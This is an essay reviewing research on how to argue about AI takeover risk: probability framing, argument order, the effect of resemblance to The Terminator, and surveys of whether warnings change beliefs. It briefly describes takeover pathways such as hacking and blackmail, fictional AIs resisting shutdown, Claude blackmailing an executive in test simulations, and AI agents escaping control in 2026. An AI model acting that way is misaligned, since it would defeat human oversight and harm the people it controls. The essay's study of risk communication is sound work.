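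*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) is closer to arguments about risk than the consumer examples are. In its first experiment, all 376 participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They then marked how likely infection seemed on a slider with no numbers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. Those who read about a single kind of flea averaged 56.2, and those who read about seven kinds averaged 61.1, as support theory would predict. But a third group, who read about the seven kinds and the chance of infection from each, such as 8%, averaged 47.9.

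In another experiment, 308 people read about a medicine that causes headaches. Some read that it does so in 70% of patients by acting on one protein. Others read that it also does so in a further 0.001% by acting on a second protein. The total risk was very slightly higher in the second version, but the average answer on a ten-point scale was lower, at 6.9 compared with 7.5.

The two groups found the information about equally believable, so the drop in the headache experiment probably didn't come from distrust. Wildeford's weirdness points describe a different effect, in which a strange claim makes the speaker less credible. If both effects are real, a far-fetched pathway could weaken a message by making the speaker seem less reliable and by drawing attention to something improbable.

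Karmarkar and Kupor think that small probabilities prompt people to consider why the outcome might not happen. Ingendahl proposed a different explanation in 2024, that some people depart from the rules of probability and get the answer wrong. On either account, a speaker who recites "5% for hacking, 5% for a virus, 5% for blackmail" and then gives the total may worry listeners less than one who gives the total and lists the risks without percentages. But a skeptic needs the individual figures to check the total. The speaker can give the total first and show the breakdown to anyone who asks.

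These experiments are weaker evidence against adding a far-fetched argument without numbers, because the drop depended on numbers and appeared even when neither cause was far-fetched. When 400 people read about an 86% chance of an allergic reaction, their average answer was 77.4 if the risk came from one pollen and 70.5 if it was split between two, at 46% and 40%. Without numbers, the longer list of fleas raised the average. Karmarkar and Kupor therefore give some support to the idea that adding nanobots weakens a good hacking example, but they haven't tested it.

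### Strongest first or strongest last

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher who has reviewed much of the research on persuasion, concludes in his textbook *Persuasion* that it makes little difference overall whether a speaker puts the strongest argument first or last, though he adds that a speaker who might run out of time should put it first. This gives only limited support to people who prefer scenarios with familiar means of takeover and want to start with hacking and leave the strange material until later.

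That exception applies to much discussion of AI takeover. A senator may get called away, and an editor may keep only one sentence. Readers can stop at any time, and those who dislike the opening won't reach the argument that might have persuaded them. Most experiments keep participants until the end, so they can't measure this loss.

Order has a clearer effect on impressions of people. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1940s, people who read that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious formed a better impression than people who read the same words in reverse. If listeners judge speakers similarly, opening with nanobots could affect how they receive everything that follows, including an ordinary point about computer security. But Asch's participants knew only six words about the person, so the effect may be weaker when listeners already know the speaker's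 reputation, as they might with a Nobel laureate.

The order of speakers in a debate can also matter. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested this in 1959 with the two sides of a court case. When people read one side straight after the other and gave their verdict a week later, the side they had read first had an advantage. When people read the two sides a week apart and gave their verdict immediately after the second, the second side had the advantage. Someone who shares a panel with a skeptic therefore can't be sure that speaking first is better.

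How a speaker handles objections may be more important than the order of the arguments. In a 1999 meta-analysis, O'Keefe found that messages that raised objections and answered them were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, which mention no objections. Messages that raised objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones. These are averages across many subjects, so the results could differ for an unusual topic.

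Bensinger advised speakers to admit that their beliefs sound strange. O'Keefe's results suggest that such an admission may make speakers slightly less persuasive if they move on without answering the doubt. "I know this sounds like science fiction" is probably less effective than "This sounds like science fiction, but companies lost control of AI agents during tests in 2026, and here is what happened". Speakers also need to pick an objection that their listeners have. For example, hardly any of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities survey said that AI has no body.

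### One message in three versions

Suppose a campaigner writes a message that starts "Companies are building AI systems whose aims they can't fully control, and such a system could take control from us." The campaigner can then continue in three ways.

In the version with known means first, the next sentences are: "It could break into the computers that run banks and power grids, and pay or blackmail people to help it. It might also invent molecular machines that nobody could stop." The version with nanotechnology first contains the same two claims in the opposite order. The version without a pathway replaces both claims with "We can't say how it would win, just as we can't say which moves a chess program will use to beat us."

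None of the experiments above used a message like this. The table gives the most natural prediction from each line of research for a skeptical listener who finds hacking believable but molecular machines absurd.

| Line of research | Known means first | Nanotechnology first | No pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible causes raise belief | Raises it, unless hacking was already on the listener's mind | Raises it less, since attention goes to a cause that seems unlikely | No gain |
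| Support theory | Raises it | Raises it about as much | No gain |
| Untypical examples lower belief | Little change from hacking, some loss from the machines | Clear loss | No loss |
| Ease of imagining | Raises it | Lowers it | Lowers it if the listener tries to picture a takeover and can't |
| Weak arguments dilute strong ones | Less persuasive than hacking alone | Less persuasive than hacking alone | Nothing to dilute |
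| Order of arguments | Slightly better if people stop listening early | Slightly worse if people stop listening early | Not applicable |

The sharpest conflict is over whether opening with nanotechnology is better than naming no pathway. Support theory implies that it is, because any example adds some support. Research on untypical examples suggests that naming none is better, because a weak example can displace better ones that the listener would have thought of unaided. For a doubtful audience, the second prediction seems safer, since it comes from experiments designed to find where support theory fails. For nanotechnology enthusiasts, nanotechnology would no longer be a weak example, and the conflict would mostly disappear.

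It is less clear how much more likely a takeover would seem if a presenter described known means than if they described no pathway. Support theory predicts a rise, but Sloman and colleagues found that typical examples didn't change people's estimates. The effect probably depends on what listeners already have in mind. A network engineer who already worries about attacks on the power grid won't learn much from hearing about one, but someone who believes that a computer program can't affect the physical world might learn a lot.

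The research also conflicts on whether to keep the final sentence, about molecular machines. Support theory and the research on varied examples suggest keeping it, because it adds a very different kind of pathway, while the dilution research suggests cutting it. Campaigners who believe in the machines have an honesty reason to mention them, and the memory-list result suggests doing so outside the claim, with a sentence such as "I expect an AI would find stranger methods too, but nothing I've said depends on that."

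No line of research in the table clearly favors opening with nanotechnology for this listener, and several rank that option last. That is a fairly good reason not to open with it with skeptics. But it doesn't follow that a scenario using known means would work much better, or any better, than one that specifies no pathway.

A good test would need at least two more versions, one with hacking alone and one with the machines outside the claim. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the order or the content made the difference. The researchers would also have to ask about takeover in general, because asking how likely the described events were would measure how much people liked the story. The Istanbul forecasters' answers showed that this can differ greatly from the probability of the outcome.

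## What resemblance to science fiction does to a warning

A pathway can put listeners off because it seems unlikely, or just because it reminds them of a film. Most people already know such a film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of the listed AI films, including *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity.

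People who warn about AI takeover disagree about whether resemblance to science fiction helps them, partly because they are often talking about different effects. A listener may dismiss a warning because it resembles a film, believe it because of a film, or accept it but picture the wrong danger, such as humanoid robots that hate people. Correcting one of these effects can make another worse. Telling an audience that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* might correct their picture of it, but it might also lead them to conclude that machines won't try to kill anyone.

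### Films as evidence

In 2007, Yudkowsky coined "generalization from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating events in a story as if somebody had observed them. A screenwriter chose what Skynet does in *The Terminator* to make a good plot, so the film isn't evidence of what a real AI would do. People who expect an AI takeover because they have seen the film make this mistake, and so do people who expect a human resistance to win because it does in the film.

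Dismissing a takeover because it resembles a film is no better. The existence of the films should change someone's estimate only if studios would be more likely, or less likely, to make them in a world that is heading for takeover:

odds after = odds before × P(films, if takeover is coming) / P(films, if it isn't).

Audiences enjoy stories about murderous machines whether or not AI takeover is a real danger, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the stories hardly change the odds. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, would put the ratio a little higher, arguing that people write stories about rogue AI because it is plausible that we could build something more powerful than ourselves and that it might not share our goals. But many films are about ghosts, so a premise doesn't have to be very plausible to support a film.

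Viewers may not keep films and facts apart. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave propose that people build "synthetic experiences" from stories, which then affect how they understand real politics. They reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and remember only the facts. If so, someone could fear AI partly because of Skynet while sincerely giving other reasons.

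### A thousand Americans and "killer robots"

The most direct tests come from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human making the decision. A coalition led by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Critics accused the campaigners of using Hollywood images to frighten people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out that this accusation makes sense only if the phrase "killer robots" makes people more afraid.

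She tested it that year in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half the respondents read a question about machines choosing targets in dry military language that stressed "weapons", while the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked about support for a ban, using the phrase "killer robots" for half the respondents and a technical description for the other half.

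The wording made almost no difference, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error. Under either description, most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported a campaign to ban them.

A survey of this size could have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two percentages near 50% is about

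1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.06,

or six percentage points either way. The dry wording also described machines that kill people, which may have reminded respondents of films without any help from the word "robot".

Carpenter (2013) doubted from the start that films explained the opposition. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, she pointed out that American films and television show armed robots in many ways, not only as rebels against humanity. She thought the uprising story had become prominent because people were already worried about machines deciding to kill.

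The pattern of answers gives her some support. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was strongest among highly educated and well-informed people and the military, and at both ends of the political spectrum. Carpenter notes elsewhere that active-duty troops were the most opposed of the military respondents. If films had mainly frightened people who knew little about weapons, one would expect less opposition among the well-informed and the military. But these are correlations, and soldiers may dislike such weapons for reasons of their own.

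When respondents explained their opposition, most cited moral principles such as the need for human judgment and for someone to be accountable for mistakes. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) warns against relying on such evidence, because people who oppose all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, and people who have never thought about a subject give unstable answers to open questions. These problems weaken Carpenter's account of why people objected, but they affect the comparison of names much less, because the people who oppose all weapons should have been split about evenly between the two groups.

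### Reminding people of films

In another experiment in the survey, people reported which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young analysed the effects in a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarise on the political science site Good Authority. The table gives their results.

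| What differed between respondents | Who decided it | Opposition to the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The name "killer robots" | Chance | No significant difference |
| Film questions asked first | Chance | No significant difference overall |
| Having seen many science fiction films | The respondents themselves | Higher among heavy viewers |
| Film questions asked first, among heavy viewers only | Chance, within a self-selected group | Higher still |

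The link between watching many films and opposing the weapons is a correlation. Science fiction fans may differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology, and any of these differences could explain the link. The last row is better evidence of cause because the reminder was randomly assigned, but it covers only the most devoted fans, a small part of the sample.

The result also differs from Carpenter's earlier report, in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), that neither film viewing nor the reminder had a significant effect. The two articles seem to describe the same 1,000 people, so the second doesn't independently confirm that the name makes no difference, and the effect among fans appeared only when the researchers looked at the data in more detail. That effect needs to be replicated with new respondents before anyone relies on it.

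Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans are nervous about these weapons mostly because of the weapons themselves. That seems the best reading of the evidence, although a list of film titles is a much weaker reminder of science fiction than a large picture of a metal skeleton above a newspaper article.

### What the campaigners feared

Scientists had been warning about autonomous weapons for about six years before the campaign began. When a group of them, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused. According to Carpenter in *The SkyNet factor*, they worried that people would see the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. The resemblance to films therefore seems to have lost the scientists allies before the public had given an opinion.

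Like disarmament groups, researchers who work on warfare were afraid of looking foolish, according to ICDS (2018), an Estonian security think tank. It says this fear long made them reluctant to mention science fiction, although most of them are fans.

At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, one expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours developing them, accused the coalition campaigning against them of relying on "pathos" and "hype". No campaigner at the meeting mentioned *The Terminator* in their arguments, but their opponents did.

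By then the campaigners had decided to use the comparison themselves, but only briefly. They used the phrase "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, then moved quickly to law and technology. In documents for governments, they wrote about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". They also chose a friendly robot as their mascot. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, thought that people would have science fiction in mind even if nobody brought it up, and that it worked well to mention it and then turn to the real world.

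For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter studied these choices by interviewing leading campaigners in depth and observing campaign events. Interviews, unlike a survey of the public, can show why an organisation rejected an issue or picked a name, but they can't establish that the name worked. Carpenter thinks it attracted journalists, but journalists were comparing these weapons to *The Terminator* as early as 2007, so the name may have made little difference.

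A reader of Carpenter's 2013 post worried that a comic-book name like "killer robots" would make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that her test had found little effect in either direction. But she had asked whether people opposed the weapons, not whether they considered the issue urgent or the weapons likely, and people can oppose the weapons without taking the campaign against them seriously.

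### What fans of science fiction think about AI

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults about AI itself in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later.

In the first survey, about 29% of respondents mentioned robots when asked what AI brought to mind, which suggests that a speaker who warns about AI will often have to correct that mental picture. Another 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction were neither more nor less favourable towards AI than similar people who didn't.

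How often people watched science fiction also had no significant overall link with their support for AI, or with changes in that support between the two surveys. But some links appeared when Brewer and colleagues considered people's other habits. The table shows the support their model predicted in the second survey, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
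|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, may have led fans to see menacing AI in films as exaggerated. Conversations may have had the opposite effect because frightening films are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are guesses. Together, these interactions explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to watch films or read the news. Surveying the same people twice shows which habits came before a change in opinion, but some other difference between those people could have caused the change. If the explanation about news is right, the link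 may have changed since 2020, because fans now read about AI agents breaking into real companies.

An earlier experiment by Bingaman and others, which Brewer and colleagues describe, bears more directly on journalists' use of Terminator pictures. Participants saw AI presented as either a source of progress or a danger out of control, along with images that were either friendly robots or menacing ones such as Skynet. Support for AI was lowest among those who got both the warning and the menacing images, so those images don't seem to have made people dismiss the warning. But lower support for AI doesn't necessarily mean that people thought a takeover more likely.

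A 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults did ask about likelihood, but for other technologies. It covered uploading human minds to computers and terraforming, which means changing another planet so that people can live there. Neither is close to being possible. People who said they became mentally and emotionally immersed in science fiction were more likely to expect both to happen, and they were more supportive of terraforming. Watching a lot of science fiction was directly linked to support for mind uploading, but once the analysis accounted for immersion, it was not directly linked to thinking that either technology was likely.

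This fits the idea that stories make strange technologies seem more believable. But the result would look the same if people who already expect such technologies get more absorbed in films about them, and a single survey can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. People who want to live forever may also want to believe in mind uploading, whereas few people want to believe in a takeover.

### Is it like *The Terminator*?

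Most prominent people who warn about AI reject the comparison to science fiction. In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest Kelsey Piper, who writes about AI risk, whether that was for real. Piper said she didn't think AI risk looked much like *The Terminator*. She thought stories about robots who come to hate humanity had damaged work on the subject, because people who think of those stories will find the whole idea ridiculous.

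Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in a 2018 interview with Sam Harris. He said that everybody in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He added that nobody sensible expects computers to start wanting to harm people for no reason.

skluug thinks Piper should have said yes. Nobody who asks the question wants to know about time travel. They want to know whether machines might really exterminate humanity, and for people who fear exactly that, "yes" is the more honest answer. skluug suspects that speakers deny the resemblance because they don't want to sound silly, and then describe something that sounds just like the film. The audience is left wondering whether it has misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

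The usual disclaimer about malicious film robots also gets *The Terminator* wrong, because Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew after they discuss shutting it down. Both are fairly good illustrations of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to stay running and remove whatever stands in their way. Speakers who use the disclaimer could use Skynet to explain their own view instead.

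A Vox article by Dylan Matthews shows how a writer who tries too hard to avoid the resemblance can misdescribe a scenario. According to its headline, an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*. Matthews described a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek "influence", and took this to mean influence over people, but Christiano had meant to include control of the military. Christiano later said that this part of his scenario was more like *The Terminator*, though he wasn't sure whether the article's theme had caused the misreading or the misreading had led to the theme. Matthews thanked skluug for the corrections and admitted that he hadn't seen the film in a while.

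But not every speaker can honestly give skluug's "yes." Someone who expects gradual disempowerment can truthfully say that it won't look like the film. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI tries to protect its own goals, as Skynet does, but it gains control through office politics years before it kills anyone. skluug also concedes that *The Terminator* leaves out superintelligence, since its humans and machines fight on roughly equal terms. A listener who takes the film as a guide could conclude that a better army would solve the problem.

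skluug's other argument is that films can build support for action. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how people saw a comet hit Jupiter, then watched *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, at about the time when work on asteroid detection was winning political support. The films may have helped, but so did a real collision, and Ord himself isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. The history of *The Terminator* is also an awkward precedent. skluug marvels that one of the most famous threats in fiction should be so neglected in reality nearly 40 years later. If a famous film were enough to make people take a danger seriously, that would be hard to explain.

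### From weapons to superintelligence

The evidence about killer robots may not fully apply to AI takeover, because the name "killer robot" is nearly literal. Someone who hears it and imagines a machine shooting people has understood the main objection to autonomous weapons, whatever else they get wrong. But if they imagine the same thing when they hear about AI takeover, they miss hacking, bribery, engineered viruses and lobbying, and may think there is no danger as long as nobody builds armed robots. Speakers who warn about superintelligence therefore often have to correct this picture, which Carpenter's campaigners could leave alone.

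The question about weapons also differs from the one about takeover. Carpenter asked whether people wanted a kind of weapon that militaries were already moving towards. Almost nobody wants AI to take control from humanity, so the dispute is over whether it could happen. A film comparison might make takeover seem less likely without changing people's disapproval of it, and none of the weapons experiments tested for that effect.

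One small piece of direct evidence on dismissal comes from the Rethink Priorities survey, in which hardly any of those who rejected the extinction statement called the fear science fiction. The resemblance to films might still influence some who simply said that extinction wouldn't happen, since people can find an idea silly without knowing why.

For officials and professional audiences, the history of the campaign is probably a better guide than its surveys. Disarmament organisations turned the scientists away because they expected ridicule, and opponents brought up *The Terminator* at a meeting where no campaigner had mentioned it. A speaker at a legislative hearing on AI should expect the comparison and have an answer ready. One possible answer is "Skynet has roughly the motive I'm worried about, but a real system wouldn't need robots or a war." It takes a few seconds to say and corrects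 the misconception without denying the resemblance. It suits only speakers who believe it, and nobody has tested whether it works.

A test would have to measure belief and understanding separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a useful design. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a randomly chosen briefing about its risks, and the researchers also looked at how participants themselves then described AI systems. An experiment on film comparisons could give everyone the same takeover warning and add a Terminator picture, a denial of any resemblance, the short answer above, or nothing. Participants' estimates of the chance of takeover would show whether they dismissed the warning, and their descriptions of the danger would show what they thought it was about.

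## Whether takeover warnings change minds

Soares tells people who fear AI to say so plainly, while Trippenbach and colleagues think most of the public will shut out a warning about extinction. Both have tested their ideas on real audiences, as have several other researchers. The results look contradictory. In some studies a warning made people more worried, in another it made no clear difference, and in another it did worse than messages about jobs and children.

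### Before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such dangers, described an early test in its 2023 *Paper Summary*. The test consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read a news article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The material included a 500-word Vox explainer, a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's fears and a video of Elon Musk. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

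Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to wipe out humanity. After the warning, an average of 40% ranked AI higher than before or added it to their list. That figure leaves out anyone who moved AI down, so it isn't a net change.

The study had no control group. People who answer the same question before and after an alarming video can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it. The researchers also didn't check whether the higher estimates lasted.

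In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also giving some people neutral material to read. They were mainly testing whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it, but 97 of their 815 American participants read a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a report on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety (which published the 2023 extinction statement), a *New York Times* article about Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. Everyone else read plain explanations of either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that services such as Netflix use.

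Participants answered questions on five-point scales before and after reading. The table shows the averages for the Doomsday group and the changes in the four groups with neutral packets.

| Question | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| How positive is AI's effect on society? | 2.25 → 1.85 | Rose by 0.05 to 0.13 |
| How much can testing do to make AI safe? | 2.17 → 1.85 | Rose by 0.13 to 0.27 |
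| Could humans lose control of AI? | 3.21 → 3.07 | Fell by 0.29 to 0.75 |

The researchers judged these changes with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor states how many times more probable the data are if a change occurred than if none did:

BF₁₀ = P(data given a change) / P(data given no change).

Values between ⅓ and 3 counted as inconclusive. In the Doomsday group, the factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society, 37 for safety testing, and 0.68 for loss of control. So the packet made people think worse of AI and trust safety testing less, but the result was inconclusive for loss of control, the question closest to takeover.

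That last result is hard to interpret because the questions changed. Before reading, people said how much they agreed with three fairly mild claims, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they were asked about three stronger ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but it probably would have fallen whatever people had read.

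The groups that read neutral packets offer a better comparison. All five groups began at almost the same level, between 3.17 and 3.23. After reading, the Doomsday group averaged 3.07, while the two groups that read about language models averaged 2.88 and 2.81. Compared with those two groups, the warning may have raised concern about losing control by roughly 0.2 points. The gap is about 0.6 points for the groups that read about recommendation systems, but after half an hour of reading about film suggestions, they may have been picturing a different kind of AI. The paper reports no test of either difference, so this is only weak evidence that the warning worked.

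The packet hardly changed people's answers overall about whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, so it didn't simply make them believe any dramatic claim about AI. They did describe a chatbot in more human terms after the warning than before, which might matter to speakers who worry that audiences picture AI as a film villain. The paper calls the evidence for this change strong, but the Bayes factor it reports is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

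All the participants took the survey between January and May 2026, before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and none had a background in computer science. The Doomsday group read three texts together, so the averages can't be used to separate the effects of each. Some readers may have responded to Hinton's reputation, some to the blackmail and some to an argument.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

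Bareis and colleagues, among others, complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, about 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

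The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a warning itself changes belief, because participants were randomly assigned to read it and the control group answered the same questions. But the effect is small, and it looked weaker when the third experiment used a ten-point scale.

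For the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which combines whether AI can cause the harm with whether it will. A reader who became convinced only that AI could wipe out humanity might therefore give a higher answer without expecting that to happen. The researchers noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

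The test for distraction measured how the existential headlines changed people's views of immediate risks. A negative number in the table would support the critics.

| View of immediate risks | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
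| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjusted P values correct for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After the adjustment, only the result in the first row is clearly significant, and it contradicts the critics. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment just misses significance, and it didn't recur in the third.

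In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their paper's firmer title. They measured only what individuals thought just after reading some headlines. People can easily worry about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The critics' complaint is largely about how such institutions divide their attention, and an experiment on individual readers can't settle that.

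Whatever they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about equally large effects if they happened. These general ratings may be the more useful result for a speaker, because they suggest that a warning can make people think takeover more likely and still leave them thinking it less likely than biased algorithms and lost jobs.

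### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches there, chaired the event, and he and Soares surveyed the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the results for the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered both before and after the event.

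The evening consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation and a short question session. Kestin raised objections during the conversation, which made the event closer to a two-sided message than to a plain lecture. One objection was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

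According to the paper, these results are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. The calculation uses only the 35 people who changed their answer:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The two surveys are good evidence that the audience's answers moved up, but they don't show why, because the formula contains nothing about the talk and no comparison group heard a different lecture. Attendees answered anonymously, but they may still have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just spent an hour with. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. Soares also both gave the talk and co-authored the study.

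The shift depended strongly on how much people already knew.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers didn't move most simply because they started lower. They might have moved most because the arguments were new to them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only at the end of the evening. People whose minds the talk had just changed may have decided they had known less than they thought, which would exaggerate the pattern.

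Two of the ten people in the bottom row moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections Kestin raised, but they call the result tentative, and two people are too few to support much of a theory. It is a little more telling that none of the ten moved up, presumably because they had already heard the arguments.

Above all, this was not a skeptical audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The average starting estimate of 50.5% was also far above the 16.2% average (5% median) that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, although that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. People who attend a talk by the author of a book with that title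 are mostly interested already. The event shows that such people can become more worried, but a speaker can't expect the same from skeptics.

The rise in people's estimates doesn't make the higher figure more accurate. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had changed their minds and weren't just confused. But a good speaker for the other side might have made people equally confident in lower estimates.

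### Warnings for AI researchers

AI researchers expect to judge the arguments themselves, whereas members of the public can defer to experts. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. Gates and Collin Burns also studied which written materials such researchers found compelling. The researchers preferred pieces aimed at people in machine learning, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine-learning researchers. But people can find a text compelling without changing their minds, and reactions may have changed since 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

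Field (2025) measured changes of mind directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field turned the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews into nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Then 111 people with machine learning experience rated the statements. About two-thirds were academics, and roughly one in eleven worked on AI safety.

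Each person was then supposed to read one of four short texts and rate the statements again:

- an argument by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither existential risk nor AI of human ability and served as the control.

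Only 87 people continued past the reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Field found no significant difference between the texts, though readers rated Russell's the most convincing.

It would be easy to conclude that researchers are immovable, or that any warning is as good as any other. The study is too small for that. With 87 people there were about 22 per text. If answers in each group varied about as much as they had at the start (a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale), the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be roughly

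1.96 × 1.2 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.7 points.

Looking at each person's change would probably reduce that margin, but the study could still have missed an effect as large as any in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Field lists the sample size among the study's limitations.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the one from Harvard. Many of Field's participants were technically skilled but new to the arguments. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the case for takeover, or knew only the name. If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, these people should have changed their minds more than they did. Field's texts took less than five minutes to read, so an hour with a speaker might have had more effect. Or perhaps people with technical training quickly think of objections that an audience at a book talk wouldn't.

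Some of Field's participants wrote down what they found implausible. One objected to extrapolating from past progress, which "you simply cannot do". Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". In the four published answers, no one objected to a particular pathway, and two participants disputed whether AI will become capable enough to seize control. The answers are a small selection, but they suggest that a better account of how an AI would seize control might not have addressed these readers' objections.

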